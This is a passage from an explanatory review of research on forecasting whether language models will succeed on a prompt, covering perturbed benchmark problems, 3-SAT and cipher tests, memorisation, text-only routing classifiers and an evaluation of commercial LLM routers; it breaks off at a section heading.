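These models are now old, and the strongest current ones have little left to gain on the unedited problems. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which tests models on problems from MATH, with 96.4% when the leaderboard closed to new models in January 2026. The closest comparison for somewhat newer models is *RIDE* (2025), which rewrote competition problems to make them harder and tested 23 models, which lost an average of 21.7% of their original accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on one set of problems and stayed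 at 100% on the other. However, the researchers had used GPT-5 to remove rewritten problems that were unsolvable or had wrong answers, which may have favoured it. *RIDE* also changed the problems more than MATH-Perturb did with its minimal edits, so the original and rewritten texts are less alike.

### An added irrelevant remark

Adding an irrelevant remark can also make a question harder. In an example from *GSM-Symbolic*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The edited version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

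The largest recent experiment of this kind used a graduate economics exam. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The problems had a median length of 226 words, and the passages added about 37. Each model answered every version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without, which produced about 45,400 graded answers. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them.

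Accuracy was 58.7% on the original problems and about 46% with the irrelevant passage. After adjusting for model and problem, Akimitsu estimates the loss at 12.3 points (standard error 2.7). Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the passage, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Reasoning models were more accurate overall but did not clearly lose less. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Strong models have therefore not closed this gap as they have some others. Akimitsu left the models' reasoning at its default settings, so higher settings might have helped.

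Akimitsu also asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings were a poor guide to success. Their correlation with accuracy on the original problems was only −0.185. The table divides the ratings into four groups of roughly similar size:

| Model's own rating | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with the passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
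| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

The models' ratings identified the hardest problems to some extent but did not separate the two easiest groups. A predictor that ranked the attempts by these four groups would have an AUROC of about 0.60.

The passage hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest-rated group and 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu left out every problem that a model had solved less than half the time, the relationship between difficulty rating and loss of performance was about half as strong.

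The ratings did even worse at comparing the two versions of the same problem. On average, models rated the version with the passage 0.18 points easier than the original, although they were less likely to solve it. The difference is small and might be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a useful predictor would have rated that version clearly harder.

Length alone probably doesn't explain why irrelevant remarks lower accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) lengthened grade-school maths problems with harmless filler. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when models answered directly and by 1.6 points when they reasoned first. To tell whether a remark will do harm, a predictor would need to judge whether the remark looks relevant and whether the model will wrongly use it.

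### Same format, different structure

Logic puzzles allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can generate as many as they like in exactly the same format. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", each with three parts. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. A random formula almost always has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost never when there are many. The change happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and conventional solvers need the most work near that ratio. A random formula near that ratio looks much like any other, although a predictor could find the ratio by counting clauses and variables.

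In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models on about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables. In one version, the variables were dishes, each clause was a person's preferences (for example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie), and the model had to find an order that satisfied everyone. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well when the ratio was far from the peak, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the peak than the other models on the easy formulas.

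*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) found no such dip. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at low ratios, where most formulas are satisfiable, and close to zero at high ratios, where most are not. The size of the formulas may explain the disagreement. Hazra and colleagues mainly asked for a solution, which a model can't produce by always answering "satisfiable", but they found a similar dip when they asked only whether a formula was satisfiable.

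On random formulas, a predictor could therefore forecast the success of these biased models very well just by counting clauses. To remove this clue, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of formulas that differ by a single edit, one satisfiable and the other not. For example, no values of A and B make the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" all true. If the last clause is changed to "not A or B", all four are true when A and B are both true.

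A model that calls every formula satisfiable is right about exactly one formula in each pair. A predictor has to work out which formula is satisfiable to predict which answer will be correct, just as it had to test whether each number was prime when a model called every number prime.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs for each formula size and counted a pair as solved only if the model judged both formulas correctly. With 25 variables, GPT-5 solved 79% of the pairs, while models not designed for reasoning typically solved fewer than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 solved 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

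Researchers who build conventional solvers faced a similar prediction problem long before language models. To forecast a solver's running time, they computed dozens of features of each formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the pattern of variables that share a clause. They also ran solvers briefly and recorded their progress, then fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of the running time from these measurements. SATzilla, a system from the 2000s, used such forecasts to pick a solver for each formula, much as a router picks a language model. The short trial runs go beyond the surface form because they start work on the problem.

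Forecasts for a solver may not carry over to language models, however. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same number of clauses per variable and the same maximum clause length. On the largest formulas, a standard solver ran into 51 times as many dead ends in one family as in the other. Verma then gave three language models 60 smaller formulas from each family. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 20 and 17 points higher on the family that is easy for solvers, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 32 points lower on it. The average difference across the three models was 1.7 points, which is consistent with no effect. Solver difficulty would therefore be a poor predictor of these models' success, even if it were measured very well.

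### Same task, rarer content

Two prompts can also set the same task but differ in how common their content is in models' training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. One of its tests was a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "gur png fng ba gur zng" means "the cat sat on the mat", and "gur zng fng ba gur png" means "the mat sat on the cat". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, but the second sentence is much less likely.

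The experiments confirmed the prediction for models from 2023. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of them with OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most likely kind of decoded text and 47% for the least likely kind. The model also tended to write more before answering when the right answer was unlikely. The coded text gives little sign of how likely the answer is, so a predictor would have to decode it first. A short program could do that almost instantly, and a model that can run code could avoid the problem by using the same program.

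Facts can also be easy to recall in one direction and hard in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It usually named Tom Cruise's mother (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) correctly, but often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across many such families, it was right 79% of the time when asked for the parent and 33% when asked for the child.

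To rule out differences in how often a name appears online, Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that has seen the fact only in this order can describe Daphne Barrington but typically fails to name the film's director. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" does not always imply "B is A", so some reversed questions would be unfair. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person.

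These figures are for GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model may correctly answer far more of the questions about these families in both directions. The celebrity questions are less likely than the ciphers to mislead a success predictor, because an obscure name in the question is a visible sign of difficulty.

### Same meaning, different format

The opposite experiment keeps a prompt's meaning and changes only its presentation. If accuracy changes, it can't be because the problem demands something different. Długosz and colleagues review work from 2024 and 2025 which found that even changing the letter case or the separators between parts of a prompt could alter accuracy greatly. In their own tests, Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt.

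Verma found an extreme case with pigeonhole formulas, which state that more pigeons than holes can each have a hole to themselves. These formulas are always unsatisfiable. Verma took five of different sizes and made 15 versions of each by consistently renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses, so a clause that read "1 or 2 or 3" might become "8 or 5 or 2". Llama 3.3 judged all five originals correctly but only 6.7% of the altered versions. Llama 4 Maverick got every original wrong and also judged 6.7% of the altered versions correctly. Both models date from a time when such failures were more common, and five formulas are a small sample, but Llama 3.3's accuracy dropped by at least 87 percentage points on each formula.

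Ordinary rewording lowers accuracy much less, especially for strong models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested models on 130 maths problems and 520 reworded versions. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the rewordings, a difference equivalent to one problem in 130. Some small models lost more, including a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which fell by 9.6 points.

A text-only classifier's input includes the format, so in principle it can learn these effects, but it needs success labels for the formats users will choose. If all its training prompts come from benchmarks with one fixed layout, it cannot learn that another layout lowers a particular model's success rate.

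### Memorised questions

Memorization could also explain the drop in accuracy, because many of these pairs start from a famous question. A model may have answered the original correctly only because the question and its answer were in its training data.

This certainly happens with well-known riddles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 new versions with different answers. The leading models they tested, released between October 2024 and May 2025, solved almost all of the originals but did far worse on the altered versions, often repeating the stock solution. Many of the changes made the puzzle trivial for a person but harder for the models.

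MATH-Perturb allows a more direct test, because 164 of its problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Developers are more likely to have trained their models on the training set. Averaged over the 18 models, simple edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the training problems and left it unchanged on the test problems, at 51.2%. MetaMath 13B is the clearest case of memorisation. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems.

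Hard edits lowered average accuracy on the test problems by 18.2 points. Memory of particular questions therefore explains little of the drop, although the test problems have also been public for years. Models may instead have memorised a method and applied it where it no longer works. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this.

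Other experiments avoid memorisation by using new questions. Akimitsu's economics problems do not appear in any public source in their current form, with or without the irrelevant passage, and random 3-SAT formulas are new each time. Accuracy still differed greatly in both cases, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

A success predictor has to account for differences in accuracy whether they come from memory or from reasoning. If a model has memorised a famous riddle but fails on an altered version, a good predictor has to give the riddle a high score and the altered version a low one. Memorisation does, however, affect how common such pairs are. A typical request about someone's own spreadsheet or travel plans doesn't closely resemble a famous question whose answer the model might repeat, so altered riddles and benchmark questions may exaggerate how often similar-looking prompts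 differ in difficulty. To measure how often they do, researchers would need to sample real requests, find the ones that closely resemble each other and compare the model's success rates on them.

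## Classifiers trained on the text of the prompt

Researchers measure how well a classifier can forecast success on ordinary benchmark questions by training text-only classifiers on thousands of prompts and testing them on others. Most of these experiments involve routers, because routing benchmarks already contain success labels for a pool of models. Pairs of nearly identical prompts show how far apart success rates can be, but not how well a classifier can forecast success on ordinary questions.

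### From word counts to neighbours

The classifiers that need the least compute rely on simple counts, such as the number of words in the prompt. For example, a classifier could start from a score of 2, subtract 0.01 for every word, and apply the logistic function σ. It would predict an 82% chance of success for a 50-word prompt and a 27% chance for a 300-word prompt.

Counts predict failure well when they measure what makes a task hard. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) generated 96 arithmetic problems and defined their difficulty as the number of digits times the number of operations. A simple text-matching rule can extract both numbers from the question. In two runs, their product alone predicted a small model's failures with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83.

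Few real requests have such a formula, so most classifiers start from an embedding. A network called an encoder produces the embedding, and a much smaller component turns it into a forecast. That component can be logistic regression, the weighted sum described earlier, or a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests (is the 17th number in the embedding above 0.2?) and forecasts the success rate of the training prompts that gave the same results. A random forest averages the forecasts of many such trees.

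Usually the encoder stays frozen, and training changes only the small component. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder on the success labels. This can move the encoder's representations of two similarly worded prompts apart if their labels differ, but it requires far more labeled prompts.

Nearest-neighbour voting needs no training. The system stores the embeddings and labels of past prompts, finds the k stored prompts closest to a new one, and uses each model's success rate on them as the forecast for that model. If k is 5, and model A answered four of the neighbours correctly and model B three, the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.6, so a router that ignores cost would pick A.

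By 2022, researchers in AI evaluation were training small "assessors" to predict whether a larger model would succeed, so that a system could reject a question before the larger model ran. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) lists a dozen early routers and how they were trained. Hybrid LLM (2024) used a classifier trained on automatic scores of answer quality to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. RouteLLM (2024) was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

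### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, testing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They used the same split between training and test prompts for every method and tried up to six encoders with each.

The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and none of the differences that could be tested was statistically significant. Nearest-neighbour voting was among the leaders on every benchmark. Hybrid LLM came last, about 11 points behind the best method, but it was designed for two models and these pools contain between 9 and 112.

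Even the best combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the oracle router, while always using the best single model was 11.4 to 37.2 points less accurate. Routing therefore gained at most 0.8 points over the best single model on the benchmark where that model came closest to the oracle, and at least 7.8 points on the benchmark where it was furthest away.

The table shows how nearest-neighbour voting did on each benchmark, and how much of the gap to the oracle came from hard prompts, averaged over 12 routers. In most of these pools, a prompt is hard if at most three models answer it correctly. In EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, the limit is 33.

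| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy | Concordance | Hard prompts, share of all | Hard prompts, share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.8% | 0.805 | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 0.887 | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 0.768 | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 0.665 | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.2% | 0.680 | 43.2% | 80.7% |

When one model answers a prompt correctly and another does not, the router should score the first model higher. Concordance is the share of such pairs in which it does. Suppose the router scores models A, B and C at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on a prompt, and A and B answer correctly but C does not. The router correctly ranks A above C but wrongly ranks B below C, so its concordance on this prompt is 1/2.

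A router can have a concordance above 0.5 without distinguishing between prompts. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 30 prompts, and B is right and A wrong on 10. A router that always scores A higher has a concordance of 0.75. The values in the table could therefore come largely from differences in the models' overall strength. The learned routers improved on nearest-neighbour voting by at most 0.006.

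The routers also seem to choose mostly by which models are strong overall. They picked the strongest model about as often on hard prompts as on all prompts, although the correct answers to hard prompts came from a wider range of models. On hard prompts they scored between 51.5 and 66.4 points below the oracle, compared with 4.6 to 10.8 points on the other prompts. Part of that difference follows from how hard prompts are defined, since a router has more ways to choose wrongly when only two of nine models are right.

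Some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of prompts, yet the typical difference in accuracy was about half a point or less. When two routers chose different models, usually both models succeeded or both failed. In the remaining cases, each router picked the successful model about as often as the other.

Even within the four larger subject groups of Nine-by-30k, the best router was 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle, so mixing many subjects in one benchmark does not explain the gap either.

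### More data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning

To test whether these routers just needed better training, Lu and colleagues expanded the training set of Nine-by-30k from 23,027 to 302,371 prompts, tripled the encoder to about 340 million parameters and fine-tuned it. The table gives the average accuracy of eight routers on the same test prompts.

| Change | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
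| None | 68.14% | – |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

More data and fine-tuning work better together than their separate gains would suggest, as expected if fine-tuning needs many labels. All eight routers improved, and their average concordance rose to 0.680, from at most 0.667 for the frozen versions, but they were still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour voting with a frozen encoder and the larger training set also reached 69.38%. It averaged results over 750 neighbours for each prompt, which is closer to measuring how well models do on a topic than on a particular question.

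With fine-tuning, the larger training set raised the score by about 0.8 points. Two sizes of training set are too few to establish a rate, but if each further increase of similar size added as much, closing the rest of the gap to the oracle's score would take at least 15 more, which is impossible. The oracle's score may also be unreachable with any amount of training data.

### How much of the gap is luck

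Part of the gap could still come from lucky answers, which count as successes for the oracle. When Lu and colleagues used majority votes over ten answers in the check described earlier, the oracle's accuracy fell by only one point.

The check is reassuring but imperfect. It compares the new oracle with the best router's original accuracy of 68.4%, which still comes from single answers. Majority voting also rounds success rates up or down, so a model that answers a question correctly six times out of ten counts as always right. The oracle therefore still scores higher on that question than a router would on average by choosing the same model.

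*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) uses a more suitable ceiling, which is the highest success rate of any model in the pool on each prompt. A router that has to commit to one model can't expect to do better than this, so the rest of the oracle's score is luck. In Chen's example, ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one is right 65% of the time, but a router that picks one model can't do better than 10%.

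Chen applied this to 11 open models with 30 recorded answers per question, again assuming independence. Luck added 0.4 points to the oracle's score on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of 500 MATH problems and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Lucky guesses probably contribute to the last figure. With 30 answers per question, the method tends to underestimate luck slightly. A companion report on current reasoning models, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), also found that luck added little.

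*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 294 questions, then repeated the test with identical settings. Although the temperature was zero, 5.4% of the scores changed. The oracle beat the best single model by 31 questions in the first run, and by 29 when an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right both times.

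The best routers trail the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points, much more than these estimates of luck, but the estimates come from other models and questions.

### Neighbours from the same dataset

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues investigated why such different methods reach the same accuracy. They found the 100 training prompts closest to each test prompt in RouterBench, which combines seven datasets, and SPROUT, which combines six. On average, 95.5% of these neighbours on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT came from the same dataset as the test prompt, compared with about 30% expected from random selection.

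Averaging over such neighbours gives roughly each model's average score on that dataset, or on a topic within it. A router could get the same information from a table. Torti and colleagues tested a router that was given each prompt's dataset and topic and looked up the model that had done best there. It was competitive with far more elaborate methods. The classifiers do well on familiar data because datasets differ in difficulty and in which models handle them best, and embeddings separate datasets very well.

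Embeddings are much worse at telling hard questions from easy ones within a topic. Torti and colleagues measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of models that answered it correctly, and compared each prompt with its ten nearest neighbours on the same topic and with the topic as a whole. On RouterBench, the average difference in difficulty was 0.246 for neighbours and 0.257 for the whole topic, so neighbours were only 4% closer. On SPROUT they were 25% closer, perhaps because some of its topics contain narrower, unlabeled groups of questions. Noise also limits these figures, because each prompt's difficulty is estimated from one answer from each of 11 or 13 models.

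Lee's results with newer models are similar. On 29 of the 294 questions, another model could have improved on the best single model. Using a fixed model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of these, and choosing separately for each language recovered two more. That left six questions for a router that reads individual prompts. These figures overstate how well the fixed choices work, because Lee used the same questions to choose the models and to score them. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of task type from the effect of dataset.

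A year earlier, Li also found that well-tuned nearest-neighbour voting matched or beat complex routers, but gave a more optimistic explanation. Li credited strong locality, meaning that prompts with similar embeddings benefit from similar models. The two explanations are compatible, because similar prompts will benefit from similar models if nearly all of a prompt's neighbours come from its own dataset. But the small differences within topics suggest that locality is much weaker between individual questions than between datasets.

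### Datasets the router has never seen

The accounts imply different results on unfamiliar prompts. If embeddings captured what makes a question suitable for a model, neighbours from other datasets should still be useful. To test this, Torti and colleagues removed one dataset at a time from the training data and tested routers on the removed dataset.

They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, and averaged that score over 13 penalty sizes, from zero to very large. In the table, "text embedding" means an ordinary encoder that places texts with similar meaning close together.

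| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| The same, restricted to neighbours with the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Weighted average of datasets, text embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted average of datasets, hidden states | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

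Nearest-neighbour voting with a text embedding did no better than always using the best single model. When a prompt's own dataset was held out, about 80% of its neighbours came from one other dataset, which was rarely the best predictor of the models' relative performance. On RouterBench, it was the best predictor in only 7 of 91 combinations of held-out dataset and cost penalty.

Li reports that simple routers do better than complex ones on unfamiliar prompts. This need not contradict the table, because Li compared routers with an oracle and a random choice, and a router can beat other routers and a random choice without beating one good model used for every prompt.

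Torti and colleagues then found two ways to improve the router. The first uses several training datasets instead of only the closest. A classifier estimates how much a prompt resembles each dataset, and the router averages each model's results across the datasets, using these estimates as weights. The second replaces the text embedding with a hidden state, a list of numbers that a language model computes partway through processing a text. They ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and took the hidden state at the last token.

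Qwen2.5 was not one of the models the router could choose, so this method still uses only the prompt's text. The hidden state is a different embedding of the prompt, from a network trained to respond to text rather than to match similar texts. With it, the share of neighbours that had the prompt's answer format (multiple choice or free-form) rose from 76% to almost 100% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT. Restricting the ordinary embedding to neighbours with the right format recovered most of the hidden state's gain on RouterBench but little of it on SPROUT.

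Much of the benefit of hidden states on RouterBench comes from forecasting cost rather than success. A router needs to forecast both the accuracy and the cost of each model, and the researchers used hidden states for one forecast at a time. Using them only for cost raised the score from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while using them only for accuracy raised it to 0.6754. The accuracy forecast mattered more on SPROUT. When cost was ignored, no router beat the best single model on held-out datasets in either benchmark.

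### When similar text means similar difficulty

When all the questions come from a single dataset, a classifier gains no advantage from recognising a question's source. In such a test, Pishehvar and colleagues gave a set of questions to a large model, Gemma 3 12B, and saved each question's embedding and success label. They then predicted the model's success on a new question by taking a vote over the labels of the most similar stored questions, with closer questions counting more.

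The AUROC was 0.908 on their arithmetic problems but 0.518 on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, which is hardly better than guessing.

Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this drop before running the GSM8K test. They had estimated the difficulty of each stored arithmetic problem from the difficulty of its neighbours, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true values. Arithmetic problems with longer numbers and more operations look different as text and are also harder, so problems with similar text have similar difficulty. For GSM8K, where they defined difficulty as the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, the correlation was only 0.23. The question doesn't state the number of steps, and one story about apples can need two steps while another needs six.

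The drop is too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain because the tests used only 60 arithmetic problems and 100 GSM8K problems, with a single run of each. With 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true value on GSM8K could be around 0.6. The system also had only 150 stored GSM8K problems to search, and a larger collection might have contained more useful neighbours. Two datasets are too few to show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as the correlation weakens.

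Stored outcomes were slightly more informative about the small model, Gemma 3 1B. They predicted its failures on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.607, far below the 0.872 from disagreement among the model's own sampled answers. However, retrieval needs much less computation because it replaces ten sampled answers with one embedding.

The correlation is also a useful test before building a router, and it requires only embeddings and some measure of difficulty for past prompts. If a prompt's neighbours do not share its difficulty, voting among them is unlikely to predict success within that kind of task.

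### Getting more out of the text

The strongest evidence for reading the prompt comes from systems that do more than compare topics. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (Frick et al., 2025) fine-tunes a language model to predict from a prompt the strength of every model in a pool. The logistic function σ converts the difference between two models' strengths into the chance that people will prefer the first model's answer. If the strengths are 1.2 and 0.2, that chance is σ(1), or 73%. In January 2025, a router built this way ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers.

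This shows that prompts help predict which model people will prefer. But preferences also depend on style and tone, and a model that writes well about poetry may do so on nearly every poetry prompt. The advantage seems to disappear when the target is correctness rather than preference. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, a version of the method with frozen encoders averaged 76.5%, half a point behind the best method.

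*VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) keeps nearest-neighbour voting but compares analyses of the prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A language model first writes an analysis of how much the prompt demands in seven areas, including reasoning, knowledge retrieval and coding. The system embeds this analysis, finds the 30 past prompts with the most similar analyses, and scores each model by its accuracy and cost on those prompts. Two requests for a website may use almost the same words even though one needs a simple personal page and the other a complicated application. Their analyses should differ more than their wording does.

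In the fairest test, Tang and colleagues changed only the text that the system embeds. Embedding analyses instead of prompts raised the score, which weights accuracy at 0.8 and cost at 0.2, from 42.4 to 48.6 on RouterBench and from 40.0 to 42.6 on LLMRouterBench, a newer collection. The past prompts that the system found were also closer in Rasch difficulty to the new one. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers people prefer rose from 54.6% to 57.7%, but this is a difference of only about 16 votes.

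The paper's comparisons with other routers are harder to interpret. Its version of nearest-neighbour voting, taken from another software package, scored only 43.6% accuracy on RouterBench, whereas Lu and colleagues found voting to be among the best methods on that benchmark.

VDAR-Router mainly saves money. On RouterBench it was right 75.0% of the time at 57% of the cost of always using the largest model, which was right 77.2% of the time. The analysis adds about 1.4 seconds per prompt when a small model writes it. Training and test prompts came from the same datasets, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help with prompts from other datasets.

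The system is still text-only, because it receives nothing from the model that will answer. But its written analysis can go beyond the prompt's surface form, which is what a reader picks up without working on the problem. For one request to simplify a sum, the analysis mentioned convolution identities and generating functions, which are techniques for solving the problem that do not appear in the question.

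Analyses by Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, were nearly as useful as those by Gemma 4 31B. The RouterBench scores were 47.3 with Qwen's analyses and 48.6 with Gemma's, and the LLMRouterBench scores were 42.4 and 42.6. If the method relied on solving the problems, the larger model should have had a much bigger advantage. The analyses probably help by naming the kind of skill a prompt needs, which is more informative than its topic but well short of a solution. Tang and colleagues did not test pairs such as the coffee and car-wash questions, where identifying the hidden requirement already gives the answer.

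The gains from hidden states and written analyses are another reason the 21-router comparison cannot establish a limit for all text-only classifiers. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders of at most 340 million parameters, and every router had to choose after one quick pass over the prompt. A much larger model could solve the problem from the same text and then predict whether a weaker model would succeed. That would still count as prediction from text and might work well, but running the larger model on every prompt would eliminate most of the savings from routing.

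## Tests of commercial routers

In the most detailed test so far, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) found that none of six commercial routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost (*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*). Companies that sell routing see far more prompts than academic researchers and can use methods they don't publish, which could give them better predictors, but the test gives little sign of this.

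### A random choice between two models

Wang and colleagues used 800 test prompts from 17 benchmarks (their own list has 18 sources). The prompts are split equally among eight categories: coding, instruction following, knowledge, maths, question answering, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Most of the routers have several settings that trade cost against quality, 14 in total across all routers. In late August 2026 they recorded which model each router picked for each prompt. They then ran that model themselves and graded its answer, so costs and accuracies are comparable across routers.

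The baseline picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model from Google, and Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort, the most accurate model in the study. Sending a larger share of prompts to Opus 5 raises both cost and accuracy, so the researchers could adjust that share to match each router's cost. Azure's router, for example, got 72.8% of prompts right on its balanced setting, at $15.69 per 1,000 prompts. For the same cost, the random baseline would get about 81.2% right.

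To see whether the routers responded to difficulty, Wang and colleagues used a correlation measure called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed it, and a model's ability as its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Gamma compares every pair of prompts that differ in difficulty and went to models of different ability:

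γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the harder prompt went to the stronger model, and D is the number in which it went to the weaker one. Suppose four prompts, from easiest to hardest, go to the weak, strong, weak and strong model. Four pairs have different models, and the harder prompt went to the strong model in three of them, so gamma is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A router that always gives harder prompts to stronger models has a gamma of 1, and one that chooses at random has a gamma of about 0.

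| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Accuracy | Difference from random pair, in points | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | +0.08 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −0.16 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −0.01 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | 0.00 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −0.07 |
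| OpenRouter auto-beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −0.03 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | +0.10 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | +0.18 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | +0.07 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −0.12 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.15 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.12 |
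| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | +0.12 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | +0.05 |

Thirteen of the 14 settings did clearly worse than the random pair. The exception was vLLM Semantic Router, which the researchers had given their own training data. Its difference from the random pair was within the margin of error.

This baseline is demanding because Wang and colleagues chose the pair knowing how the 26 models had performed, and Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two weeks before the test. They also compared routers that lacked this model with a random choice between two GPT-5.6 models from July. Nine of the 14 settings still did worse than the random choice, and the other five were within the margin of error.

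The comparison's results also depend on both which models a router can use and how well it chooses among them. A router could choose sensibly from a poor set of models and still lose. Shuffling each router's choices among the prompts would isolate how well it chooses, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

All the prompts come from benchmarks, which may not resemble what customers ask, and each is a single message rather than part of a conversation. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some grades reflect luck. Wang and colleagues work at Fastino Labs, an AI company, and may have a commercial interest in how other companies' routers perform.

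### Four patterns in the routers' choices

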